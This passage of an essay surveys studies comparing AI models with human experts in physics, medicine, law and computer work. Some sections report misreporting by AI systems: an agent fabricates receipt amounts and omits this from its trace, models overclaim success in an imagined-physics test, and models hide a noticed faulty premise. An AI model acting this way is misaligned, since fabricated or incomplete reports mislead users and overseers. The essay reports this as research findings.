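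For the orbits, the planet's state replaces the pad. In Newton's theory, this state, made up of the masses, relative positions and velocities, determines what happens next. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of numbers calculated from the state, and compared the copies with a reference model that received the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

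They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. In five samples it found five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even include the distance. From the reference model's predictions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

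The network had not found Newton's law of gravity, but Vafa and colleagues read too much into the five odd formulas when they conclude that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The samples were drawn at random from the same network's predictions, and a search for a formula always returns something, so five odd formulas are what one would expect if the predictions followed no simple law.

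A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. Training the transformer on records of the board game Othello raised none of its probe scores and lowered one. But when the researchers then trained it to identify which player had more tiles on the board, it reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for an identical network trained from scratch.

### Why it found ellipses

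*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the form of the data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It had to learn the layout of space from examples and learned it only roughly. Without a good representation of space, a network cannot work out a force that depends on distance.

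Liu and colleagues gave a similar network plain coordinates, and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with small errors. It then predicted orbits well, in Kepler's way. When it could use 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less exactly. When it could use only the last two positions, the force was the more exact of the two. Two points alone do not fix the shape of an ellipse, but over a short time step Δt,

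next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

so the network needs the acceleration, which Newton's law supplies. The version with the longer memory made more accurate predictions. Training for prediction therefore favoured the ellipses, although Newton's law explains more.

This reply has two gaps. The sun had the same mass in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finding the force in the network's activity also does not show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

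### From a small network to a large model

Researchers know all of a small network's training data and the law that governs it, so the orbit study can establish that near-perfect prediction is possible without learning the principle. It cannot show how often this happens in large language models, whose training text includes Newton's law many times. Their situation is more like that of a physics student who knows the law and has to recognize that it applies.

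Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of this with three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. In the paper's example prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5 per cent, so a straight line would fit the known values nearly as well as an inverse-square law. That could explain why a model missed the law there, but not why it predicted badly. An agent that could write a program and test formulas might do much better.

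Researchers can also infer too much from the failures of small networks. Vafa and other colleagues had earlier trained one on taxi routes through Manhattan. Because it made impossible turns, they concluded that it was far from having learned the true street map. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) report in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that they and a third researcher later found an accurate map inside the network. The errors came from a separate mechanism for locating the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on longer trips and detours.

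### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". When they asked whether those words rhyme, it answered that they do not.

Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question whether examinations made for people are valid for models. An examiner can test a student's understanding of haiku with a few questions because people misunderstand haiku in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong, and all her examples will be wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could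 answer all of them correctly. Passing such a test shows that a model understands the concept only if models misunderstand things as people do. If a model can misunderstand haiku and still define it correctly, a correct definition is no longer good evidence that it understands haiku.

This argument is sound, but its condition is stricter than necessary. A test can still work for a model that has misunderstandings no person has, as long as the questions catch them. Examiners could therefore try to repair a test by adding questions. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, which helped only modestly.

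The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to recognise examples of each concept, produce one that met extra constraints, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The potemkin rate, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing gets half the answers right on the recognition task, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers there, which makes a rate of 1 equivalent to chance.

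| Task | Published potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the results, but wrongly halves all three rates. Its better point is that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply. The study has no human baseline. This matters most in game theory, where one task was to invent a game whose equilibrium has a player choose the first action with a stated probability. Many students who can define that equilibrium would fail this task. Gemini 2.0 Flash got every game-theory example wrong but only 18 per cent of those about psychological biases, so much of the overall rate may reflect difficult tasks. The broken rhyme is more convincing evidence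 because the task is so easy.

Comparing a model with itself requires no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then judge them in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so 2 per cent of the time or less. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

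Queloz and Beckmann argue that GPT-4o had some understanding of the rhyme scheme, since it could both explain the scheme and spot the broken rhyme. They suggest that separate mechanisms may handle explaining, checking and writing, and that the mechanisms with the right rule may not control what the model writes. If so, an agent could do better than its base model just by checking each draft against its own definition, as long as the scaffold or the base model prompts it to check.

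Later work also finds a gap between stating knowledge and using it, but its size varies widely between benchmarks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character in a story knows or thinks with how well they use this to predict and judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on the first and 27.5 per cent on the second. On another, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at using the knowledge than stating it. The researchers' interventions closed part of the gap, which suggests that the models had some ability they were not using.

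### Do models go wrong where students do?

The keystone argument depends on whether models misunderstand things as people do, and the evidence so far is mixed. In the Spanish medical examinations, the questions that were hard for models only partly matched those that were hard for graduates. But one Gemma model made much the same errors as people about soup and stoves.

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, made the comparison with a physics test that had never been online. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of basic ideas, in this case about relative motion. They gave its 21 questions to three models from late 2025, 30 times each. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 and GPT-5.2 73, while 267 first-year students averaged 62. (GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, and scored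 about 85 with it on.)

The models' errors looked different from the students'. On a question about adding velocities, about 84 per cent of students were right, while GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times. When a model erred, it tended to choose the same wrong option each time, whereas the students' wrong answers were more spread out. This repetition is unsurprising, because running one model 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 30 students. Most of the models' errors, including those on the velocity question, also came from misreading the hand-drawn pictures, so they are weak evidence of whether the models misunderstand motion.

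One error did come from language. The English translation of a question used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity theory, and GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. After the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80 per cent of the time. "Comoving" might have misled an English-speaking physicist too, but the students read the original Italian, which has no such connotation.

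### Sorting physics problems again

Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, informally repeated the experiment in which physicists sorted problems by principle and beginners by appearance, this time with GPT-5 Thinking. The original problems were unavailable, so he used 60 questions from his own final examinations and asked the model to group them by how similar their solutions were. Its groups included forces and Newton's laws, momentum and collisions, and electromagnetic induction. Kortemeyer judged that the groups were based on method, but were less abstract than a single group for energy conservation across mechanics and electricity would have been.

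This is weak evidence of expert sorting because it was a single run and the groups resemble the chapters of a textbook. In ordinary exams, questions that look alike also tend to need the same method, since a circuit question usually mentions a battery or a capacitor. Chi and colleagues addressed this in their second study by using problems that looked alike but needed different laws. New problems of that kind would be a much better test for a model.

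Kortemeyer's other example separates method from appearance more clearly. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in a lift that a cable pulls upwards. The scale reads

reading = T × m / M

where T is the tension in the cable, m is her mass and M is the total mass of lift and passenger. The problem then moves the lift to the Moon with the same tension, and afterwards replaces the woman with a toddler a fifth of her mass. Students who put numbers into formulas straight away recalculate everything for the Moon, where the reading is the same because gravity cancels out. They also tend to divide the woman's reading by five for the toddler, which gives 129 newtons. The correct answer is 137, because the total mass has changed too. GPT-5 Thinking derived the formula first and avoided both mistakes. But Kortemeyer had published a study of this problem about a decade earlier, so the model may have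 met it in training.

### Asking when a method stops working

Researchers still seem to rarely ask a system when a standard method fails and then test it on cases where the method works and cases where it doesn't. The editing task in the potemkin study comes close, because turning an example into a non-example requires changing a condition that matters.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) sets its problems in imagined worlds, where familiar physics may not apply. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Five trials per model are too few for a reliable ranking, but the models failed at different stages, which a single score would not show. The test also recorded whether a model claimed more than it had achieved. Gemini did so in all four of its failed trials, and Claude in one of its two. The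 calibration criterion predicts such unwarranted confidence in unfamiliar cases if a model relies on shallow matching.

Researchers can also test each condition of a rule separately. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses models that label texts for social scientists. In one theory of morality, a text should be labelled "care" only if it presents someone as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant, takes a stance towards it, and is not really about fairness, loyalty or authority. A model might agree with human labellers just by picking up words for harm. Pita proposes asking the model about each condition, requiring a passage from the text as evidence, and combining the answers by a stated rule. When a label is wrong, the researcher can see which condition the model misjudged. But the researcher has supplied the rule, so success would not show that the model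 would have applied all the conditions unprompted.

A model may also recognise that a request rests on a faulty premise and answer it anyway. *RPCBench* (2026) tests this with requests for recommendations. Across 31,172 responses, seven reasoning models identified the fault in their reasoning traces about four times in five. In 27 per cent of those cases, the final answer did not mention it. A tester who read only the answers would wrongly conclude that the models had missed the fault in these 6,625 responses.

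## Comparing which facts change a judgement

Medical educators and legal scholars find out which facts matter to a person's judgement by adding or changing facts and recording how much the person's answer changes. Each field developed its own version of this method, and researchers have since applied both to language models.

### Adding a finding to a case

A script concordance test gives a physician a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new finding. Suppose a man has chest pain and is short of breath, and the physician suspects a blood clot in his lung. She then learns that he took a 14-hour flight two days ago. She rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

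Such questions may have no single right answer. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, describe the test as a tool for complex situations in which experts may disagree. It therefore scores an answer by its popularity with a panel of experienced physicians:

credit = panel members who chose the answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

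Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

Experts do not get full marks under this rule. A physician drawn from the same population as the panel would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. In Lambert and colleagues' test on radiotherapy for cancer, specialists averaged 77 out of 100, residents 71 and medical students 52. To score 100, a system would have to give the panel's most common answer every time, which experts don't do.

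McCoy and colleagues tried the method on language models in a 2025 NEJM AI study. They collected 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, with results from 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully trained) physicians. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gives scores of 63.6 per cent for GPT-4o, 58.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58.5 for o1-preview and 54.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models matched or beat students on several of the sets but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The published version covered ten models and reached much the same conclusion, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*.

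Although o1-preview far outscored physicians on Brodeur's cases about managing patients, it did worse than GPT-4o at judging how much one finding should count. Being good at reaching a conclusion from a complete file evidently does not guarantee being good at this.

AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' low scores to overconfidence. If that means they moved too far in response to new findings, they would lose a lot of marks under the scoring rule. In the example, a model that answers +2 earns 0.17, while one that rates the flight irrelevant earns 0.5, even though +2 is in the direction most of the experts chose. A low score could therefore come from a model that identifies the right findings but shifts its answers too far, or from one that fails to identify which findings matter. Reporting the direction and size of the shifts separately would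 distinguish these faults. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

The result also depends on how a test handles disagreement between experts. *ER-Reason* (2025) uses similar questions based on real emergency notes, with new information arriving at triage, at the physician's examination and at admission. Two attending physicians rate each step independently, a third settles their disagreements, and the resulting rating becomes the correct answer. Under that method, if the panel's majority prevailed, four of the ten experts in the example would be marked wrong about the flight. Panels are expensive to recruit, and Alexandre Hudon has studied whether language models could replace them. A test scored by language models would measure how closely a system resembles other language models.

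### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Legal scholars have more often varied two facts independently. For example, a study might give judges case files for an appeal against a conviction. A precedent (an earlier court decision on the same issue) supports the conviction in half of the files and supports overturning it in the other half. Half of the files in each group describe the defendant sympathetically. The table gives invented figures for how often two kinds of judge would uphold the conviction.

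| Version | Judge who follows precedent | Judge who follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 90% | 90% |
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | 90% | 10% |
| Precedent opposes conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 10% | 90% |
| Precedent opposes conviction, sympathetic defendant | 10% | 10% |

Both judges uphold half of the convictions. If precedent happened to favour every sympathetic defendant and no others, only the first and last rows would occur, and nobody could tell the judges apart. With all four versions, the effect of precedent is the average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two, which is 80 points for the first judge and zero for the second.

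Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, ran such an experiment with 32 US federal judges. Each judge spent 55 minutes on one version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges and the defendant's characteristics had a large one, according to a summary that Bownds (2017) quotes in *Decision-making*. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have more influence than the characteristics. Each comparison had only about 16 judges on each side, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

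When Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, they found the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

On this measure GPT-4o resembled beginners more than experts, but it is less clear that the model was right and the judges were wrong. Spamann and Kloehn call the precedent weak, and an experienced judge may have good reason to give it little weight. The influence of sympathy is harder to defend, because the defendant's personal characteristics had no legal bearing on the appeal.

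### Kansas or Nebraska

A later experiment used a case with a clearer legal answer. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident, which required choosing between the law of Kansas and the law of Nebraska. In some versions, the court sat in a state with a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others, it sat in a state with a looser standard that favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann also varied where the accident happened, where both parties lived, and which party the file made more sympathetic.

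They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. Spamann and Klerman later wrote that judges who should have used the looser standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. Many also awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap on damages, according to a 2021 draft.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the human judges had been inconsistent and that some had made mistakes about the facts or the law.

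A perfect record here is more informative than a high score on an ordinary law exam, because a model that always picked the place of the accident would have been wrong whenever the looser standard pointed to the other state. To be right every time, the models had to combine the location of the court, the place of the accident and the parties' home. Memory may still have helped, since choice of law is a standard law school subject and a draft of the original study had been public since 2021.

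Federal judges normally have law clerks to research technical questions of this kind, so a 50-minute exercise also probably understates how well their courts handle them. Similarly, physicians' scores in the MAI-DxO study depended on whether they could use references.

### Mistakes or wisdom

The Washington Post wrote that Posner and Saran's first experiment shows either the "manifest fallibility" of human judges or their "superior wisdom" (excerpted in University of Chicago Law School, *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

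The argument for fallibility is that two defendants with the same legal claim should get the same result, whether or not the judge likes them. Judges are also open to unwise influences, such as the order in which they hear the evidence in a criminal case, according to research that the psychologist Andy Wills and his co-authors cite.

Posner is more doubtful. He pointed out in his lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, judges draw on experience and social context that their opinions leave out, so a model trained on those opinions learns what he calls the "official story" of the law without learning how judges decide. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but concedes that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a loose standard may be using the discretion that the standard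 gives.

A physician who gives tetracycline to a dying child breaks a rule for a reason that other physicians would accept. Judges who depart from the law would be showing the same kind of expertise if other experienced judges would accept their reasons.

The two experiments show little sign of this. Sympathy influenced the judges in the war-crimes case but had no detectable effect in the accident case. A wish to compensate an injured person fully could explain some of the awards above the cap, and many people would consider that a respectable reason. But habit seems more likely than wisdom to explain why judges apply the place-of-accident rule in a state that has abandoned it.

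A better test would show the same judge two versions of a case side by side and ask whether she stands by the difference between her decisions. Neither experiment could do this, because each judge saw only one version. If most judges defended the difference for similar reasons, it would be much harder to call it an error.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, looked more directly at how people and models weigh rules against fairness. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored what would be just when told to follow the law, and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to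 predict what a judge would do, but they were still far more rigid than people.

The models could evidently respond to either kind of consideration, since changing the instruction switched them from one to the other, but they did not give weight to both in the same decision. This might reflect a limit on their judgement, or they might simply have been following the instruction, because a model trained to follow instructions may interpret "follow the law" as "ignore everything else". These are also older models, the newest of them from 2025.

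Some critics would not accept even a perfect record on legal questions as evidence of legal reasoning. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that supporters of AI in law treat a persuasive answer as proof of a principled process, when the supporters' experiments show that a machine can write persuasive legal prose without one. This is a good objection to judging a model by the quality of its written opinions. It is weaker against experiments that vary the facts, because these measure which facts change the decision, regardless of how convincing the explanation sounds.

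### What counts as reasonable

Some legal standards depend partly on what ordinary people think. Courts often ask whether someone acted reasonably, for example whether a shop cleaned up a spill quickly enough. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 language models, none newer than 2025, 25 questions about reasonable amounts, putting each question to each model 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one.

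The median answers to some of the questions about reasonable amounts differed considerably.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal from the country | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
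| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgements, and write that no average answer was wildly different from people's. This is hard to reconcile with the immigrant detention figures, where the models' median was nine times as high as people's. Patel and colleagues also suggest that the models lean towards governments and corporations, but acknowledge that they did not design the questions to test for this.

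Another possible explanation for some of the differences is that the models recalled numbers from statutes, while people without legal training had to judge for themselves. Under US federal law, the government normally has 90 days to remove a person after a final removal order. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice for a landlord to give before entering a tenant's home, and nearly all the models gave that answer when asked about landlords. Lawyers might well have given the same numbers as the models, but the study did not include a group of lawyers.

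Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) says a study's results suggest that chatbots can "mimic human reasoning surprisingly well". But the study compared only answers, and the researchers told the models to reply with a number and no reasoning. The questions also gave almost no facts about each situation, so the study cannot show which facts would have changed a judgement.

It is more informative about disagreement. People's answers usually varied more than the models', and Patel and colleagues worry that the models treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. But the models varied more than people on five of the 22 questions for which the paper reports this comparison, including the one about detention. Models can also disagree sharply with each other. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025) gave different models identical cases in which one party might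 profit by breaking a contract and paying compensation. One model recommended breaking it 3.9 per cent of the time and another 100 per cent.

A model whose answer is always 24 hours may resemble an individual expert, who may also give the same answer every time, but it differs from a population of experts, whose answers vary. If every court in a country used the same model for advice, parties would no longer get different results from different judges, but any mistake in the model's standard for what is reasonable would affect every case.

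### When researchers know the right answer

Most of these studies treat experts' opinions as either the standard or one side of the dispute. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) found a legal task whose answer doesn't depend on expert opinion. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent.

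They also rewrote other terms so that the contract favoured the other side, and the models' predictions moved accordingly. When they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one third from the wording of the particular contract.

The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* reports that all six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed the usual market term. One would expect a model that relies on shallow matching to assume the usual term even in an unusual deal. But the models got most of the unusual terms right and beat every human group on them, so they must often have detected signs in the text that the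 deal was different.

Accuracy stayed at 87 per cent on another 119 contracts from company filings of 2025 and 2026. The models are less likely to have seen such recent contracts in training, although many contracts reuse old templates. The models scored 95 per cent or more on highly standardised documents such as promissory notes, but 61 per cent on clauses about who compensates whom for losses, which lawyers negotiate more heavily.

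The lawyers were wrong more often than the models, so nobody would mark the models down here for predicting contract terms differently. Being correct and resembling experts are separate standards, and a system can meet one without the other. A model that imitated the 61 judges perfectly would have reproduced their mistakes about Kansas and Nebraska. Testers have to choose a standard before they see the scores. Otherwise they can praise a model for agreeing with the experts in one study and for correcting them in the next.

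Experts differ among themselves, so a system should not need a perfect score to count as reasoning like one. In the chest-pain example, a typical expert would score 0.77 out of 1. A system with the same score would agree with the panel about as well as one of the panel's own members does.

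## Comparing the steps that agents and professionals take

Some researchers have recorded agents and people doing the same job and compared the recordings stage by stage. A recording can show whether the worker checked the figures or changed approach partway through, which a finished spreadsheet rarely does.

### Sixteen jobs on a computer

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares freelancers and agents on 16 jobs, from checking attendance records to designing a company's web page. The 48 freelancers, three for each job, had relevant backgrounds and could use any software they liked. Four agents did the same jobs: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two that used the OpenHands scaffold, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Sonnet 4.

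Raw recordings are hard to compare. People's sessions averaged 981 actions, even after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes, while agents' sessions averaged 34, partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action. The researchers turned each recording into a hierarchy of steps. Software cut the recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then joined neighbouring pieces that belonged together, named each piece's goal, such as formatting a data sheet, and grouped small steps under larger ones. To compare two workers, the researchers had a language model pair the steps with the same goal, then corrected the pairs by hand.

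By this method, agents and people shared 83.0 per cent of their steps, and 99.8 per cent of the shared steps came in the same order. The quality of their work differed much more. On the automatic checks for each job, people averaged 84.6 per cent and the agents between 34.5 and 53.0 per cent. (Wang and colleagues describe the agents' success rates as 32.5–49.5 per cent lower.) Agents wrote programs in 93.8 per cent of cases, even to design a logo, which people did by eye in drawing software.

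The figure of 83.0 per cent needs care, because the appendix gives 74.6 per cent for all pairs of an agent and a person, and 84.4 per cent for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the job and the person used no AI. Two people matched each other 83.5 per cent of the time, so an agent that reached the end resembled a person, in outline, about as closely as another person did. Agreement was lowest in design, at 72.1 per cent, which was not significantly above the 50 per cent that the researchers treated as chance.

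### What an outline leaves out

This agreement is weak evidence of expert reasoning because the task determines most of the steps and their order. Anyone turning a folder of bills into a spreadsheet has to open the bills, then take figures from them, then enter those figures in the sheet. An expert and a shallow pattern matcher would both follow that order, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

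One of the 16 jobs involved the bills. An agent that could not read the scanned images invented plausible amounts, put them in an Excel file and mentioned none of this in its reasoning trace.

| Step in the outline | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open the bills | Looks at each image | Opens the images |
| Extract the amounts | Reads them and types them in | Makes them up |
| Produce the spreadsheet | Uses Excel | Runs a program |

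At this level all three steps can match. The method makes a match more likely because the labels tended to repeat the user's instructions. One step in which the agent made up five entries had the label "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed".

The freelancers' own use of AI gives another reason to doubt that similar steps show similar thinking. Some handed a whole job to an AI tool and spent their time reviewing and debugging what it produced. These freelancers' steps matched those of people who worked without AI only 40.3 per cent of the time, far less often than the agents' steps did, but that doesn't show that the agents think more like people than these freelancers do.

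Agreement falls sharply one level further down the hierarchy. Agents matched 34.9 per cent of the finer steps of people who wrote programs and 7.1 per cent of the finer steps of people who did not. Much of this reflects the choice of tool, since workers who use the same tool for the same job tend to do similar things with it. Closer agreement did not go with better work. OpenHands with GPT-4o matched the programmers' finer steps most closely, at 60 per cent, but had the lowest success rate of the four agents. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to treat resemblance at this level as a measure of skill.

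The steps that matter most are those that could have changed the result. Proficient freelancers often checked their work partway through, for example by opening an image to see whether it had come out right, and people reread the instructions during long jobs. Most of the agents also checked their output, by confirming that a new file existed or looking at its contents. Confirming that a file exists will not catch an invented amount, so the worker has to check the amount against the bill.

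### Law students who change course

A lawyer helping to form a small business has more reasons to revisit earlier steps than someone filling in a spreadsheet, because the client may reveal something late that changes the advice. In *LawFlow*, Das, Le and colleagues (2025) had law students play the lawyers and computer science students play the clients. The law students interviewed the client, recommended a legal form for the business and drafted its founding agreement. They labelled their actions with steps from a plan that senior law faculty had helped to draw up. The researchers gave the same scenarios to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and had them choose one step at a time. The analysis covers ten scenarios.

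| Measure | Law students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in their own plan | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Loops back to earlier steps, following the faculty's plan | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Visits to each step | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Share of planned steps carried out | 53% | 77% |

The models' own plans were flat lists that left out steps such as consulting a colleague or working out what one doesn't know. When given the faculty's plan, the models went almost straight through it. The students skipped almost half of its steps and kept looping back to the rest, but the number of loops varied so much between students that the standard deviation (16.2) was larger than the mean.

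Skipping steps can be good judgement. The scenarios raised few tax questions, and the students carried out 39 per cent of the steps about tax, while o1 carried out 85 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 carried out only 19 per cent, so the two models did not both tend to complete every step. On the choice of legal form, o1 agreed with the students in 70 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 60 per cent. Das and colleagues do not treat the students' choices as correct, so a model that disagreed with the students was not necessarily wrong.

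The difference in looping has several possible explanations. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the models' straight path may come partly from how they were prompted. The students were talking to someone who could surprise them, which gave them reason to return to earlier steps. The models had only hypothetical exchanges with a client, so they learned nothing new and had little reason to go back. The students were also beginners. Some of their loops may have been the adaptation one hopes to see in an expert, but others may have been to ask questions they forgot the first time. An experienced lawyer might well have looped less. Recording experienced lawyers with real clients, and giving a model the same clients, would separate these explanations.

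### Corrections and checks in newer agents

The models in both studies are now several generations old. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (October 2026) finds a similar pattern in more recent recordings of people and agents, some of them using a screen reader. People and agents often took the same larger steps but differed in the small actions. Agents usually reached the main goal but left out secondary ones, such as seeking help or closing extra windows. They also made fewer corrections than people. They may have made fewer mistakes, since typing a long web address leaves less room for error than clicking through menus, or they may have failed to notice their mistakes. To tell which, someone would also have to count the errors left in the finished work.

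Another approach is to grade an agent's steps without comparing them with a person's. In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 320 tasks to models released up to mid-2026 and scored each turn on whether the agent pursued the right goal, avoided waste, used the available information and checked its results. Experts wrote the scoring guides for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest from those examples, subject to human review. Checking results was the weakest of the four across all models. Step scores had a correlation of 0.47 with result scores, so good results quite often followed poor steps. In one run, the agent spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before finding the right answer by chance.

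Wu and colleagues also trained smaller models on 5,000 successful runs, chosen at random or for the quality of their steps. The largest model's average score for results rose from 0.51 to 0.55 after training on the random runs and to 0.64 after training on the runs chosen for quality. All the runs had ended correctly, so the quality of the steps must have provided useful information that could not be seen in the results. But the study did not include human workers, and some experts would surely lose marks for waste.

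Agents are also still weak at reading images. The best model passed 76 per cent of the tasks without images or video in at least one of three attempts, while GPT-5.5, the best model on tasks with images or video, passed 53 per cent. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

### What experts leave out when they explain

Experts, like the neonatal nurses, often can't say what they do, because well-practised steps no longer need conscious attention. This can make it hard to write down an expert's steps for agents that lack them.

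*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts leave out when they teach a procedure. The researchers filmed three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps drawn up with the help of three other surgeons.

| Kind of step | On the list | Omitted on average |
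|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The experts were worst at stating their decisions, which newcomers need most in unusual cases. The exact percentages mean little because there were only three experts and five decisions. An expert may also have left out some steps because she does the operation differently.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering what experts leave out when they describe their work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several, including watching people work, having them think aloud, and taking them back through critical incidents, as researchers did with firefighters and neonatal nurses. Interviewers ask about specifics rather than for a general account. In *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*,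 a study of kidney surgery, interviewers took surgeons through the operation step by step. They asked what was difficult at each step, which cues the surgeons relied on and how they dealt with the difficulty. They also asked about anomalies.

In the airway study, such interviews raised the share of steps that the experts described from 44 to 66 per cent, but the experts still left out about a third of the steps.

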